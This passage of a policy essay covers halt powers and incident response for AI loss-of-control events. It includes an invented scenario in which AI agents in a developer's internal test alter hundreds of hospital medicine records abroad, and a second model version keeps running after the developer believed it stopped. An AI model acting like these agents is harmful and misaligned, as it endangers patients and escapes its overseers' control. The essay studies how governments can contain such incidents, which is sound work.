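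The same reasoning applies to the advisory council. Developers should take part in its exercises, as CNAS recommends, so that everyone knows whom to call. During an incident, however, they should only answer questions. Advice could come instead from the outside experts in Zhang and colleagues' study, who would be from government or independent organisations.

### The power to order a halt

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse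 the deployment of models that failed its tests.

OpenAI's position avoids giving one government office control over what a company may publish, which Khan calls a legitimate aim. But disclosure and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. Officials need a way to stop a model when its developer refuses to, and a rule about releases would not give them one if the agents were running in an internal test.

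Speed also matters because, as Somani and colleagues warn, containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. If a model threatened to escape control, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt its development, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes setting up circuit-breakers in advance for accidents and requiring authorisation at national-security level for measures that could escalate a conflict. Gruetzemacher also considers cases in which control cannot be regained, where a halt order would be useless and only earlier investment in resilience would help.

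Ortega cites the Federal Aviation Administration's closure of American airspace on 11 September 2001, within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, as a precedent for a fast halt. Officials could act before they understood the whole plot because they already directed air traffic and aircraft could land. No government has that kind of control over AI models, and some users may have no safe substitute if a model suddenly disappears.

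The law should treat a test run differently from a product. Halting a test run delays the developer and costs it money but harms few outsiders, so the head of the lead agency could order a halt of, say, 72 hours on reasonable suspicion. Only a minister should be able to withdraw a model that the public uses, after hearing from the council about who depends on it. Either order should require the developer to save the weights and logs, and a court should be able to review the order quickly. If the developer refused to comply, the government could turn to the company whose computers were running the model.

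Developers may be slower to report incidents if they expect an order to halt. Keeping the order short, with a clear end date, reduces that fear, and a developer that has already stopped the run would have little reason to worry.

### The first night of an invented incident

Suppose a country with no frontier developer has combined these designs. Its cyber agency leads a core group that also includes the health ministry, the national AI testing institute and an intelligence service. Members of its advisory council take turns being on call. A wholesaler in the country supplies intravenous medicines to 60 hospitals, whose pharmacy systems copy the wholesaler's product records at 5 am every day.

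At 10 pm on a Monday, staff at a developer abroad discover that agents in an internal test altered 340 of these records eight days earlier. The developer halts the run, saves the evidence and calls the cyber agency at 11 pm. The country has no jurisdiction over the developer, but its public bodies buy AI models only from companies that agree to report incidents. Khan calls procurement one of the more enforceable tools in OpenAI's blueprint, because a government fully controls it and needs no new authority to use it. If the developer sold nothing there, the country would have to hope that the developer's own government called.

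The duty officer calls back on a number from the agency's own directory, in case the call was a hoax meant to shut down a medical supplier. She wakes the wholesaler's security manager, and by midnight he has found changes made from an internet address the developer named. Altered data at an essential service is on the list of triggers, so the duty officer convenes the core group without asking anyone's permission.

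At 12.30 am the core group asks the developer for:

- the altered records and the time of each change
- the accounts and addresses the agents used
- the agents' instructions and a transcript of what they did
- every other organisation they touched
- the number of copies still running.

For each answer, the developer must also explain how it knows and what it has not checked.

At 1 am, three council members join the call: a hospital pharmacist, a hospital technology chief and an independent AI researcher. The core group asks which errors could reach a patient before anyone noticed, and what would happen if the wholesaler went offline. It does not name the developer, because the members do not need to know. The pharmacist explains that wrong stock figures are a nuisance, but a wrong drug strength could lead a nurse to give ten times the intended dose. If the wholesaler stopped taking orders,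 some wards would run short of medicines by evening.

The core group therefore asks the wholesaler to stop only the 5 am update, and the wholesaler agrees. Hospitals have already copied the false records eight times, so at 3 am the health ministry tells every duty pharmacist to check the label on anything from this wholesaler. If the developer is mistaken, hospitals will have wasted a day checking labels, which is tolerable.

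### Tuesday: checking the developer's account

By 8 am the wholesaler has compared its records with a backup made before the intrusion. It finds 412 changes that its staff cannot explain, 72 more than the developer reported. The core group bases its plans on the higher figure and asks the developer about the difference.

| What the developer reports | What the state can check without it | What remains unknown |
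|---|---|---|
| The agents changed 340 records | The wholesaler's backup | Which agent made each change |
| They entered no other system in the country | Other suppliers' logs, searched for the same addresses | Visits from addresses the developer has missed |
| Every copy has stopped | New activity from the known accounts | Copies running elsewhere |
| Nobody told them to alter the records | Intelligence about hostile groups | The agents' full instructions and reasoning |

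The testing institute can query the public model from the same family, but not the internal version involved. It asks its counterpart in the developer's home country, which has better access, to examine that version.

At 9 am the lead agency also asks the developer's home government to order a halt if it finds that any copy is still running. The two governments could lose hours debating whether the incident is serious enough, so they could agree on criteria beforehand. A blog post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, proposes eight for officials to apply in sequence. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. International organisations could then use them without waiting for states to negotiate.

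The minister can restrict the public model at home even though she cannot halt the developer's tests. Chinese regulators used similar powers in early 2026, when they restricted an AI agent called OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The council's technology chief reports that many hospitals use the developer's public model to draft letters and that two let it edit medicine records. At noon the minister orders public hospitals to block the model from editing records for 72 hours, though they can still use it for letters.

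At 4 pm a journalist who has learned the wholesaler's name calls the health ministry. The core group drafted a public statement overnight because involving more people in a response makes leaks more likely. Within an hour it publishes the statement, which names the developer and the affected products and states what is still unknown. The leak does little harm because the hospitals were warned at 3 am.

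### Wednesday and Thursday: the missing changes

On Wednesday morning the developer suggests that the wholesaler's own staff made the other 72 changes. It offers to send engineers to interpret the logs and asks the minister to lift her restriction. The core group accepts the engineers' help but does not let them advise on the restriction.

The council's AI researcher suggests comparing the times of the 72 changes, which the wholesaler has, with the running times of every version of the model, which the developer has. The changes match the running times of a second version, which the developer thought it had stopped on Monday night. The developer shuts that version down at 2 pm on Wednesday, 40 hours after the original discovery. If the developer had refused to make the comparison, the core group could have kept the restriction in place and appealed to the home government, but it could not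 have forced the developer to answer.

On Thursday the wholesaler restores all 412 records, and pharmacists check every strength before the 5 am update resumes on Friday. The health ministry asks hospitals to trace patients who received the affected medicines during the eight days before the warning. The minister's restriction will expire at noon on Friday unless she renews it. At 10 pm on Thursday, three days after the discovery, the core group knows which records the agents changed, but it is relying solely on the developer's assurance that no third version is running.
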